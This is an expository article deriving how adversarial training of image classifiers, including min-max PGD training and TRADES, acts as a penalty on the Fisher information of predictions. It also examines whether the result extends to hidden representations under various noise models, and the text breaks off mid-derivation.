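# Adversarial training as a penalty on the Fisher information of learned representations

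## Adversarial training, KL divergence and Fisher information

Adversarial training trains neural networks to be harder to fool. At each step, an algorithm makes the small change to the inputs that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered inputs. Fisher information, a much older idea from statistics, measures how sharply a probability distribution responds when a quantity it depends on changes. The two are related because a network that withstands small alterations makes predictions that respond little to its input. Several researchers have therefore interpreted adversarial training as a penalty on Fisher information, and some extend this interpretation to the internal layers that produce the network's predictions.

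### Adversarial examples

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. Such a network passes an image x, a list of pixel values, through many layers. The activations in the last hidden layer form a vector z, the representation. A final linear layer, the linear head, turns z into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into a predicted probability distribution p(y|x) over the classes y. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights w to lower the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x) for the correct label y.

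Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely visible change to an image could make a good classifier get it wrong. They found the change by searching for whatever raised the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. If a network correctly assigns an image x to class c, an adversarial example is any valid image x + δ that the network assigns to a different class, where the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

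Two norms are common measures of a perturbation's size. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But the L2 budget allows one value to change by half its full range if no other value changes, which the L∞ budget does not. Results under one norm do not automatically carry over to the other, which matters here because the theory mostly uses L2 and many of the experiments use L∞.

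### Training against the worst case

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, an L∞ attack that takes little compute. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. One network of the period misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

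The modern form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over w: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; w) ]

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and E is the average over training examples. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the allowed alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs.

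Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice it is approximated with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name performs gradient ascent on the loss here. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and projects back to the nearest permitted point if the step has left the permitted region. This projection clips each pixel's change to ±ε under L∞ and shrinks the whole alteration to length ε under L2. After a few repetitions, the network's weights are updated once using the altered images, and the process repeats with new images.

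How close PGD comes to the true maximum is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many distinct local maxima with very similar loss values. This suggests, but does not prove, that much worse alterations are hard to find by following gradients. At large budgets, networks trained only on fast-gradient-sign examples, which are made with a single large step, had no resistance to PGD. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, with seven PGD steps at an L∞ budget of 8/255, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Without adversarial training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

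### KL divergence and the TRADES objective

The min-max objective asks for the right answer on the attacked input. A second objective asks for the same answer before and after the attack, and for that it needs a measure of how far apart two predictions lie. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum running over the classes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. If a network gives two classes probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image and 0.6 and 0.4 on the attacked one, the divergence from clean to attacked is 0.226 in natural-log units, while in the other direction it is 0.311. For very small differences the two directions agree to leading order.

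Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built their method, TRADES, on this comparison. In the form that later papers generally use, the objective is

minimise over w: E[ ℓ(x, y; w) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, weighted by β, is the worst-case change in the prediction. The original formula uses the cross-entropy between the two predictions instead of the KL divergence. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which does not depend on δ, so both versions have the same worst-case δ. The weight updates differ slightly because the extra entropy term favours confident predictions.

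Raising the weight β increases accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues tested a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). They measured 91.3% accuracy on clean images and 26.5% under PGD at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5.

The second term does not depend on the correct label. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) had already used a penalty of this type so that a network could learn from unlabelled images. The term also differs from the min-max objective in its gradient, which will matter for the derivation. At δ = 0 the two predictions coincide, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and has zero gradient. An attack on it that starts exactly at x therefore cannot move, which is why TRADES adds a little random noise first. The cross-entropy loss against the true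 label normally has a nonzero gradient at x, and the fast gradient sign method depends on it.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack inflates it. Croce and Hein traced many inflated results to two faults in standard PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss shrinks to numerical zero when a network is extremely confident, so the attack stalls even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Dividing all the scores of one such network by a constant made PGD far more effective against it without changing any of the network's decisions.

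Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss unaffected by the scale of the network's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the network's decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the network without using gradients. An image counts as robust if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in nearly every case, by more than 10% for 13 of them. They proposed it as a minimum test. The robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four fail.

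TRADES can have these problems too. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) cites later work in which certain TRADES settings produced misleading gradients, and the 2019 accuracies above come from a 20-step PGD attack, so they are better evidence of the trade-off than of how robust the networks were. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 network at the L∞ budget of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. It also found that, across the 96 networks in that category with a suitable baseline, clean accuracy was still an average of 7.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture.

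### Fisher information about the input

Fisher information is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose an instrument measures an unknown x and returns a reading z with mean f(x) and Gaussian noise of variance σ². If x shifts slightly, the log-probability of a given reading changes at the rate

d/dx log p(z|x) = (z − f(x)) · f′(x) / σ².

The Fisher information about x is the average square of this rate over the readings that x would produce. Since (z − f(x))² averages to σ², the Fisher information is f′(x)²/σ², which increases with the steepness of the response and decreases with the noise. If a thermometer's reading rises by 2 units per degree, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the Fisher information is 4/0.25 = 16. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of the temperature from one reading can then have a variance below 1/16, or a standard deviation below a quarter of a degree.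 Fisher information is a local measure of how well a reading separates x from nearby values, not a count of the facts about x that the reading holds.

For a classifier the unknown is the whole image and the "reading" is a class label drawn from the network's prediction. The rate of change becomes a gradient with one entry per pixel value, and the square becomes an outer product, the matrix formed by multiplying each entry of the gradient by every other:

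F(x) = E[ ∇ₓ log p(y|x) · ∇ₓ log p(y|x)ᵀ ], with y drawn from p(y|x).

*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) already used this definition to construct attacks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* that the average is over the network's own predicted probabilities. It is not over random weights or random images, and it does not use the true label. This matrix, F(x), is the output Fisher information. For a small change δ, ½ δᵀF(x)δ approximates the KL divergence in the TRADES penalty.

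Two numbers usually summarize the Fisher matrix F, its largest eigenvalue and its trace. An eigenvector of F is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, so that Fv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. The largest eigenvalue is the sensitivity in the worst direction. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* that a small L2 attack should exploit this direction. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. It equals the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it adds up the sensitivity over every direction. For a two-pixel image whose Fisher matrix has 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the largest eigenvalue is 9 and the trace is 10.

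The trace of the Fisher matrix is at least as large as its largest eigenvalue, so reducing the trace also limits the worst case. A classifier's output Fisher matrix has no more nonzero eigenvalues than there are classes. On CIFAR-10 that means at most ten out of 3,072, so the trace is at most ten times the largest eigenvalue. The bound is looser for a hidden layer with hundreds of activations.

The Jacobian is related to Fisher information but simpler. It is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's values with respect to the input, with one row per value and one column per pixel, and it involves no probabilities. In the thermometer example, the Jacobian is f′(x), and the Fisher information is its square divided by the noise variance.

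Most machine-learning papers that mention Fisher information are referring to information about the weights, not the input. The formula is the same except that the gradient is taken with respect to the weights w. If a one-weight model predicts wx with noise variance σ², the information about the input is w²/σ² and the information about the weight is x²/σ². Doubling the weight quadruples the first and does not change the second. The Fisher information matrix for the weights is also much larger, with around a million rows even for a fairly small network, as Martin and Elster note in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019). They used the weight version to detect adversarial examples, so even a paper about adversarial examples may not be referring to the input version.

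Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* that adversarial training lowers both the Fisher information that hidden-layer representations carry about the input and the information in the weights. They start from the min-max objective with an L2 budget, rewrite it in the TRADES form, and replace the prediction y with the representation z, so that the penalty falls on the Fisher information of p(z|x). If they are right, a robust network's representation should separate an image from its near neighbours less sharply than a standard network's does. But an ordinary network computes z from x without noise, so p(z|x) has a finite Fisher information only under a chosen noise model. The original image is also easier to reconstruct from a robust network's representation than from a standard one's, which at first sight is the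 opposite of what a loss of information should produce.

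## Deriving the penalty from the worst-case change in predictions

The quadratic form ½ δᵀF(x)δ is the leading term of a Taylor expansion. The derivation assumes that the predicted probabilities are positive, which softmax guarantees, and that they vary smoothly around x.

### Expanding the KL divergence

The divergence between the predictions on an image x and on its altered version x + δ is

KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + δ) ) = Σ p(y|x) [ log p(y|x) − log p(y|x + δ) ].

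Only the last logarithm depends on δ. To second order it is

log p(y|x + δ) ≈ log p(y|x) + δᵀ∇log p(y|x) + ½ δᵀ∇²log p(y|x) δ,

where ∇² stands for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and all derivatives are with respect to the image. The zeroth-order term, log p(y|x), cancels against the first logarithm in the sum. The first-order term contributes

−δᵀ Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) = −δᵀ Σ ∇p(y|x) = −δᵀ ∇ Σ p(y|x) = 0.

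The first step uses the identity p∇log p = ∇p. The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one for every image, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

That leaves the second-order term, −½ δᵀ [ Σ p(y|x) ∇²log p(y|x) ] δ. Differentiating the logarithm twice gives

p ∇²log p = ∇²p − p ∇log p ∇log pᵀ.

Over all classes the ∇²p terms add up to zero, again because the probabilities sum to one, and what remains in the bracket is −F(x). The two minus signs cancel, so

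KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + δ) ) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ,

with an error that shrinks like the cube of δ's length. The average over the network's own predictions is essential here. With the true label in place of that average, the first-order term would survive.

### The worst direction

F(x) is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it has a full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Any alteration is a combination δ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and if its L2 norm is ε, then the squares of the coefficients add up to ε². In these terms δᵀF(x)δ = λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …, a sum that is largest when the whole budget goes to the largest eigenvalue. Hence

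max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + δ) ) ≈ (ε²/2) λ_max(F(x)), at δ = ±ε v₁.

For small ε, the worst-case term in the TRADES objective acts as a penalty of β(ε²/2) times the largest eigenvalue, averaged over the training images. The weight β and the squared budget ε² therefore affect the penalty only through their product. Miyato and colleagues drew the same conclusion about their own penalty in 2017, and in all their benchmark experiments they fixed the weight at 1 and tuned only ε.

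*Understanding Adversarial Behavior of DNNs by Disentangling Non-Robust and Robust Components* (Shi, Liao and colleagues, 2019) omits the factor ½ and gives the maximum as ε²λ_max. Terzi and colleagues omit the ½ from their introductory formula for the weights but include it in their result about representations. The omission does not change the worst direction, and tuning β compensates for it, but it doubles any divergence calculated from a measured eigenvalue.

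### The Fisher matrix of a softmax classifier

A classifier with K classes computes K scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x), the logits, and softmax sets p_k proportional to exp(f_k). Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, p the vector of predicted probabilities, and e_y the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Since log p_y = f_y − log Σ exp(f_k), its gradient is Jᵀ(e_y − p). Averaging the outer product of this gradient over labels drawn from the prediction gives

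F(x) = Jᵀ ( diag(p) − ppᵀ ) J,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix in the middle is the covariance of a label drawn from the network's prediction. F therefore depends both on how steeply the logits respond to the image and on how undecided the network is. If one class has a probability close to 1, the covariance is close to zero and F is small even where J is large.

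Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound:

λ_max(F) ≤ 2 max_k p_k(1 − p_k) · ‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector. The theorem in their main text lacks the 2, which their appendix has. Two equally likely classes show that it belongs there, because the covariance matrix then has an eigenvalue of ½ while p(1 − p) is only ¼.

The rank of F, its number of nonzero eigenvalues, is at most K − 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ by a vector of ones gives p − p = 0, so this K × K matrix has at least one zero eigenvalue and a rank of at most K − 1. F is a product that includes this matrix, so its rank cannot be higher. The vector of ones corresponds to adding the same constant to every logit, which leaves a softmax prediction unchanged and so contributes nothing to F. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, F has at most nine sensitive directions, and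 its trace is at most nine times its largest eigenvalue.

The low rank also makes the eigenvalue easy to compute. F has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, but it factors as F = AAᵀ, where A has one column, √p_k ∇log p_k, for each class k. The K×K matrix AᵀA has the same nonzero eigenvalues as F. Multiplying both sides of AᵀAu = λu by A gives AAᵀ(Au) = λ(Au), so Au is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. If u has unit length, so does Au/√λ. For ten classes, the calculation needs ten gradients and the leading eigenvector of a 10×10 matrix. Wei and colleagues use this method to generate adversarial examples during training.

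The small matrix has to contain the gradients with respect to the image. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) starts from the correct quadratic form but then replaces F with the Fisher matrix of the softmax outputs and leaves out the Jacobian. Its penalty is the sum of 1/p_k over the classes. If two networks make identical predictions on an image but the logits of one have input gradients twice as large, that network's Fisher matrix is four times as large, yet the penalty is the same for both. The penalty discourages confident predictions rather than sensitivity to the input.

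### Worst-case and random perturbations

Random noise of the same size has a much weaker effect. If δ has length ε and a uniformly random direction in n dimensions, each coordinate has an average square of ε²/n and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The average divergence is then

E[ ½ δᵀF(x)δ ] = (ε²/2n) tr F(x).

Terzi and colleagues give this expression for Gaussian noise. The worst case is nλ_max/tr F times the average, and since the trace is at most (K − 1)λ_max, this ratio is at least n/(K − 1). With K = 10 classes and n = 3,072 inputs, the ratio is at least 341, and it rises to 3,072 if the predictions are sensitive to only one direction. Random noise would have to be at least 18 times as long as the worst-case alteration to change the predictions as much on average, and the quadratic approximation may not hold at that length.

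Training on random noise penalises the trace, which reduces sensitivity in every direction, while training on the worst direction penalises only the largest eigenvalue. Miyato and colleagues compared the two in 2017 by their error on ordinary test images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error was 1.11% with neither penalty, 0.84% with random perturbations and 0.64% with worst-case ones. On CIFAR-10 the three figures were 6.67%, 6.30% and 5.81%. To test whether random perturbations did worse only because they make the weight updates noisier, they averaged nine of them per update on MNIST and tuned the penalty's weight. Random perturbations still did worse. These test errors don't measure robust accuracy, but they suggest that the choice of direction itself matters.

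### A worked example

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, worked out the penalty for logistic regression, the simplest classifier with two classes. It predicts class 1 with probability σ(θᵀx), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and θ is the weight vector. Its Fisher matrix is

F(x) = σ(1 − σ) θθᵀ,

which has one nonzero eigenvalue, σ(1 − σ)‖θ‖², in the direction of θ.

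If the weight vector θ has norm 4 and an image's logit θᵀx is 2, the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.881. Then σ(1 − σ) is 0.105 and the eigenvalue is 0.105 × 16 = 1.68. A change of length ε along θ moves the logit by up to 4ε. The table compares the quadratic approximation with the exact divergence in each direction.

| ε | Approximation, ½ε²λ_max | Exact, towards the decision boundary | Exact, away from the boundary |
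|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0084 | 0.0093 | 0.0076 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.52 | 0.35 |

At ε = 0.1 the formula is about 10% below the true worst case. At ε = 1, where the alteration flips the prediction from 0.881 to 0.119, it is 45% below. The formula also gives the same value for δ and −δ, whereas the exact divergence is larger towards the boundary. For a deep network, experiments are needed to find how large ε can be before the approximation becomes too inaccurate.

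The eigenvalue also depends strongly on the model's confidence. With the same weights, and therefore the same slope, it falls from 1.68 to 0.039 when the logit is 6, because the model is more certain about this image.

### The first-order term in cross-entropy training

The derivation applies directly to TRADES and to virtual adversarial training. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues uses the cross-entropy loss instead, which has a slope at δ = 0. With g for its gradient with respect to the image,

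max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + ε‖g‖₂.

For small enough ε this linear term outweighs anything proportional to ε², unless the gradient happens to be zero.

The Fisher matrix is still there, one order further on. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss of a softmax classifier twice gives

∇²ℓ = F(x) + Σ_k ( p_k − 1[k = y] ) ∇²f_k,

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output either their input or zero, whichever is larger. If all the other layers are linear or piecewise linear, the logits are piecewise linear in the image, and inside each piece the second derivatives ∇²f_k vanish. There the loss expands to ℓ + δᵀg + ½ δᵀF(x)δ, so cross-entropy training includes the same quadratic form as the KL objective together with a linear term that the KL objective lacks.

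If class 1 is correct in the logistic regression example above, the gradient of the loss has norm 0.119 × 4 = 0.477. At ε = 0.1, the linear term is 0.0477 and the Fisher term is 0.0084. They add up to a predicted increase in the loss of 0.0561, compared with a true increase of 0.0570. The linear term makes up about 85% of the predicted increase.

The trace provides a link between the two penalties. The trace of an outer product is the squared length of the vector, so

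tr F(x) = Σ p(y|x) ‖∇log p(y|x)‖².

The trace tr F is the expected squared norm of the loss gradient when the label is drawn from the network's predicted distribution. In the example, the squared gradient norm is 0.227 for the likely class and 12.41 for the unlikely one. Their average, weighted by the predicted probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119, is 1.68. This equals the eigenvalue found above because a matrix of rank one has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Almost nine-tenths of the total comes from the unlikely class. A penalty on the squared gradient for the true label would be only 0.227 if that label is the likely one. The two penalties agree on average if the labels in the data occur with the probabilities that the network predicts, but a network that has fitted its training labels closely can have small true-label gradients while tr F stays considerably larger.

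Shi and colleagues give a different reason for treating the objectives as one. They argue that late in training the prediction on a clean image is close to the true label, so the KL divergence from the label to the attacked prediction should be close to the divergence from the clean prediction to the attacked one. For small attacks, the absolute gap shrinks as the clean prediction becomes more confident, but the ratio hardly improves. At ε = 0.1 and a logit of 2, the attacked loss is 0.184 and the KL divergence is 0.0093, a ratio of about 20. At a logit of 6, they are 0.0037 and 0.00023, a ratio of about 16. The two converge when the attack overturns a confident prediction (they are 6.00 and 5.97 if it takes the logit from 6 to −6), but an attack of that size is far too large for the quadratic approximation.

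*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) also gives experimental evidence that the linear term dominates. It compared networks trained on attacked images with networks trained on clean images plus a penalty on the gradient norm, and the results matched closely. Training with iterative attacks also gave much the same curves as training with one-step attacks. The paper concluded that adversarial vulnerability is "largely first-order". Terzi and colleagues drop the linear term when they rewrite the min-max objective in the TRADES form at the start of their argument. That term dominates the original objective at small budgets, so their Fisher interpretation fits TRADES better than it fits the original form of adversarial training.

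### Limits on the largest pixel change

Under an L∞ limit, each pixel value can move by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so the largest first-order increase is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019) shows that training on fast-gradient-sign examples is equivalent to adding this penalty, up to terms of order ε². *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) gives the general form of the penalty, which is the expected dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm measures how much a linear function can grow within the limit. It is the L2 norm for an L2 limit and the L1 norm for an L∞ limit.

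The quadratic term is harder to maximize. The permitted region is now a box, and the maximum of ½ δᵀF(x)δ lies at one of its corners, where every pixel value changes by exactly ±ε. For a CIFAR-10 image, the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and the leading eigenvector may not point to the best one. For the two-pixel Fisher matrix with 9 and 1 on the diagonal, moving along the leading eigenvector changes only the first pixel and gives 4.5ε². The box allows both pixels to change by ε, which gives 5ε².

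Eigenvalues still give limits:

(ε²/2) tr F(x) ≤ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ½ δᵀF(x)δ ≤ (nε²/2) λ_max(F(x)).

The lower bound is the average over all corners of the box, and the upper bound holds because no point in the box has an L2 norm above √n ε. So the trace gives a lower bound on the worst case under an L∞ budget, whereas under an L2 budget it describes only random noise. The two bounds are far apart, since n is in the thousands and the trace is at most K − 1 times the largest eigenvalue.

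Wei and colleagues train under an L∞ budget of 8/255 by moving every pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the leading eigenvector. With two classes, F has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and this rule finds the exact maximum of the quadratic form. With more classes the rule is a heuristic, because pixels with tiny entries in the leading eigenvector may have large entries in the second. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) presents a related analysis using the Jacobian instead of the Fisher matrix. It matches training on L2 attacks to a penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value and uses separate penalties for L∞ attacks. Its experiments led to the same conclusions in both settings.

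### From virtual adversarial training to a theory of adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues introduced the quadratic form to this literature in 2015 as a computational shortcut. They wanted a penalty that worked without labels, so they defined it as the largest KL divergence that an L2 perturbation of size ε could cause. They called the method virtual adversarial training because the network's current prediction replaces the missing label. To find the perturbation, they expanded the divergence to second order and took the leading eigenvector of the resulting Hessian, H.

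They found that eigenvector by power iteration. The algorithm starts with a random unit vector d, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication enlarges d's component along the leading eigenvector relative to the others, so d turns towards that eigenvector. To avoid forming H, the method takes a tiny step ξd away from the image, computes the gradient of the KL divergence there, and divides by ξ. The gradient at the image itself is zero, so this ratio approximates Hd. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

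One repetition of power iteration was enough in Miyato and colleagues' 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, where test error was 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four repetitions. They inferred that the largest eigenvalue was far above the second in their networks, because power iteration converges quickly in that case, but they warned that other data or models might differ.

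Neither paper called the matrix the Fisher information. Zhao and colleagues did in 2018, in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. Their one-step spectral attack moves the image along v₁, the leading eigenvector of F(x). Because v₁ and −v₁ give the same value of the quadratic form, the attack uses whichever sign raises the loss. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they estimated F from labels sampled from the prediction, about one sample for every five classes, which cut the running time from 47.8 to 3.2 seconds. As derived above, F(x) is the Hessian of the KL divergence at δ = 0, so it equals the matrix Miyato and colleagues used in 2015, although Zhao and colleagues wrote that the two were different.

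The eigenvector attack did slightly better than a one-step attack along the loss gradient. Zhao and colleagues searched for the shortest alteration that fooled each network. Its mean L2 norm on MNIST was 1.80 with the eigenvector and 2.11 with the gradient, compared with 1.06 and 1.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 and 0.48 on ImageNet. The softmax formula suggests why the margins are so narrow. When two classes share nearly all the probability, F has essentially one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector lies along the difference between the gradients of the two classes' logits. If one of the two is the true class, the loss gradient lies along the same line. Their plot of 800 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 supports the theory more strongly. The size of the shortest fooling alteration fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue rose, so a measure of sensitivity to infinitesimal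 changes also helped predict how large a change was needed to alter the decision.

Researchers also explained the defence in the same terms. In 2017, Miyato and colleagues interpreted their own method as a penalty on the largest eigenvalue. In 2019, Shi and colleagues extended the idea to adversarial training in general, which they described as a constraint on the Fisher information between a network's input and output. These results all concern the predicted class distribution, which is random by construction. Terzi and colleagues state the same formula for a hidden representation, p(z|x), which needs another source of randomness.

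## Extending the result from predictions to hidden representations

For an L2 alteration of length ε, Terzi and colleagues state the quadratic formula for a hidden representation as

max over ‖δ‖₂ = ε of KL( p(z|x + δ) ‖ p(z|x) ) ≈ (ε²/2) λ_max(F_z(x)),

where F_z(x), the representation Fisher information, is defined like F(x) but with p(z|x) in place of p(y|x). They conclude that adversarial training regularises this matrix.

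The approximation is sound if p(z|x) is positive and varies smoothly with the image, because the derivation for labels still works with an integral over z in place of the sum over classes. The two distributions appear in reverse order here, but this does not change the leading term.

The conclusion also requires that the distribution p(z|x) exists and has finite Fisher information, and that adversarial training penalises this information even though its objective depends only on predictions. Terzi and colleagues' only worked example, logistic regression again, doesn't settle either point. The matrix they label as the Fisher information of the representation is computed from the two label probabilities, so it is the Fisher information of the output.

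### Why a hidden layer needs noise

Without added noise, p(z|x) puts all its probability on a single point, the features h(x) that the network computes from the image. If altering the image changes these features at all, the old and new distributions do not overlap and the KL divergence between them is infinite. Otherwise it is zero. A quadratic form therefore cannot approximate the divergence.

Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, has the same problem. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, review the result that a deterministic layer with a common activation function has infinite mutual information with a continuous input. Earlier researchers obtained finite values by sorting activations into bins, but the values depended on bin size. Adilova and colleagues also prove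 that ordinary dropout, which switches off random units, does not make the mutual information finite, because it replaces the single point for each image with a finite set of points that still move with the image.

The simplest remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the features. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) does this at every hidden layer. With noise of variance σ² on the representation alone, z = h(x) + noise, and

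F_z(x) = J_hᵀJ_h / σ²,

where J_h is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the image. This is the thermometer formula with matrices. The KL divergence is now exactly ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖² / 2σ², so the representation penalty is the squared distance that an attack can move the features, measured in units of the noise.

Those units are a problem because the features can be rescaled without changing the classifier. In a network with rectified linear units, multiplying the last hidden layer's incoming weights and biases by a positive number c multiplies every feature by c. Dividing the linear head's weights by c then leaves the logits unchanged for every possible image, and therefore also the predictions, the training loss and the robust accuracy under any attack. But J_h becomes c times as large, so the representation Fisher information F_z becomes c² times as large, a hundredfold increase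 for c = 10.

An objective that depends only on the predictions therefore cannot determine the size of this F_z. In practice, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the network's initial weights determine the scale. If F_z is lower in a robust network than in a standard one, the features may simply have shrunk while the head grew. A fair comparison has to remove the scale first, for instance by dividing F_z by the variance of the features across images.

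The rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged only because the noise is assumed for the analysis and not actually added to the network. The networks in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* are trained with noise. Larger features are easier to distinguish from that noise, so changing c changes the predictions.

Other noise models give other answers. Suppose the noise multiplies each feature by a random factor with mean 1 and variance σ², a form of dropout for which Adilova and colleagues prove that mutual information is finite under mild conditions. Each feature hᵢ then has noise of variance σ²hᵢ², and the Fisher information is

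F_z(x) = (2 + 1/σ²) Σᵢ ∇log|hᵢ| · ∇log|hᵢ|ᵀ.

The factor c drops out because it only adds a constant to each logarithm. But the formula grows without limit as a feature approaches zero, and the outputs of rectified linear units are often at or near zero.

Noise on the pixels also removes the scale, but it removes the sensitivity as well. If every pixel has noise of variance s², the noise reaching the features has covariance s²J_hJ_hᵀ to first order. Provided that the features' gradients are linearly independent,

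F_z(x) = J_hᵀ(J_hJ_hᵀ)⁻¹J_h / s².

Every eigenvalue of this matrix is either 1/s² or zero. Features that respond a hundred times more strongly to the image also pass on a hundred times more noise, so the matrix shows which directions affect the features, but not how strongly.

Sometimes the data are already noisy. In *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate an object's horizontal position from camera images so dim that camera noise dominated the signal. Repeated images of an object in the same position differ, so every layer has a proper distribution without adding noise to the network. However, the unknown parameter in their work is a single physical quantity, the object's position. Adversarial training concerns the network's response to each pixel of a particular image, for which there is no such natural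 source of noise.

### Noise on the weights

Terzi and colleagues take their noise model from Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, who perturb the weights instead of the features. Their starting point is that a weight holds little information about the task if changing it hardly affects the loss. They choose Gaussian noise n whose covariance Σ balances two costs. Near a minimum, noise raises the expected loss by about ½ tr(F_wΣ), where F_w is the weight Fisher information. Storing the weights precisely also has a cost, which contributes −(β/2) log det Σ, with β setting the exchange rate between the two. The total is smallest when ½F_w = (β/2)Σ⁻¹, so

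Σ = βF_w⁻¹.

The more a weight affects the predictions, the less noise it receives. Effective information is the mutual information between the image x and zₙ, the features the network computes with the perturbed weights w + n. The idea is that the perturbed networks all behave nearly the same way, so the original network cannot rely on anything the noise destroys.

The two papers disagree about what this noise is. Terzi and colleagues describe it as noise that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, injects into the classifier. Achille and colleagues insist that it is hypothetical, and that choosing it is "akin to a choice of unit in measuring information". The second reading fits the definition better because the weights are fixed after training.

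The Fisher information that weight noise induces in the features follows in a few steps. Let G be the Jacobian of the features with respect to the weights. For small noise,

zₙ ≈ h(x) + Gn,

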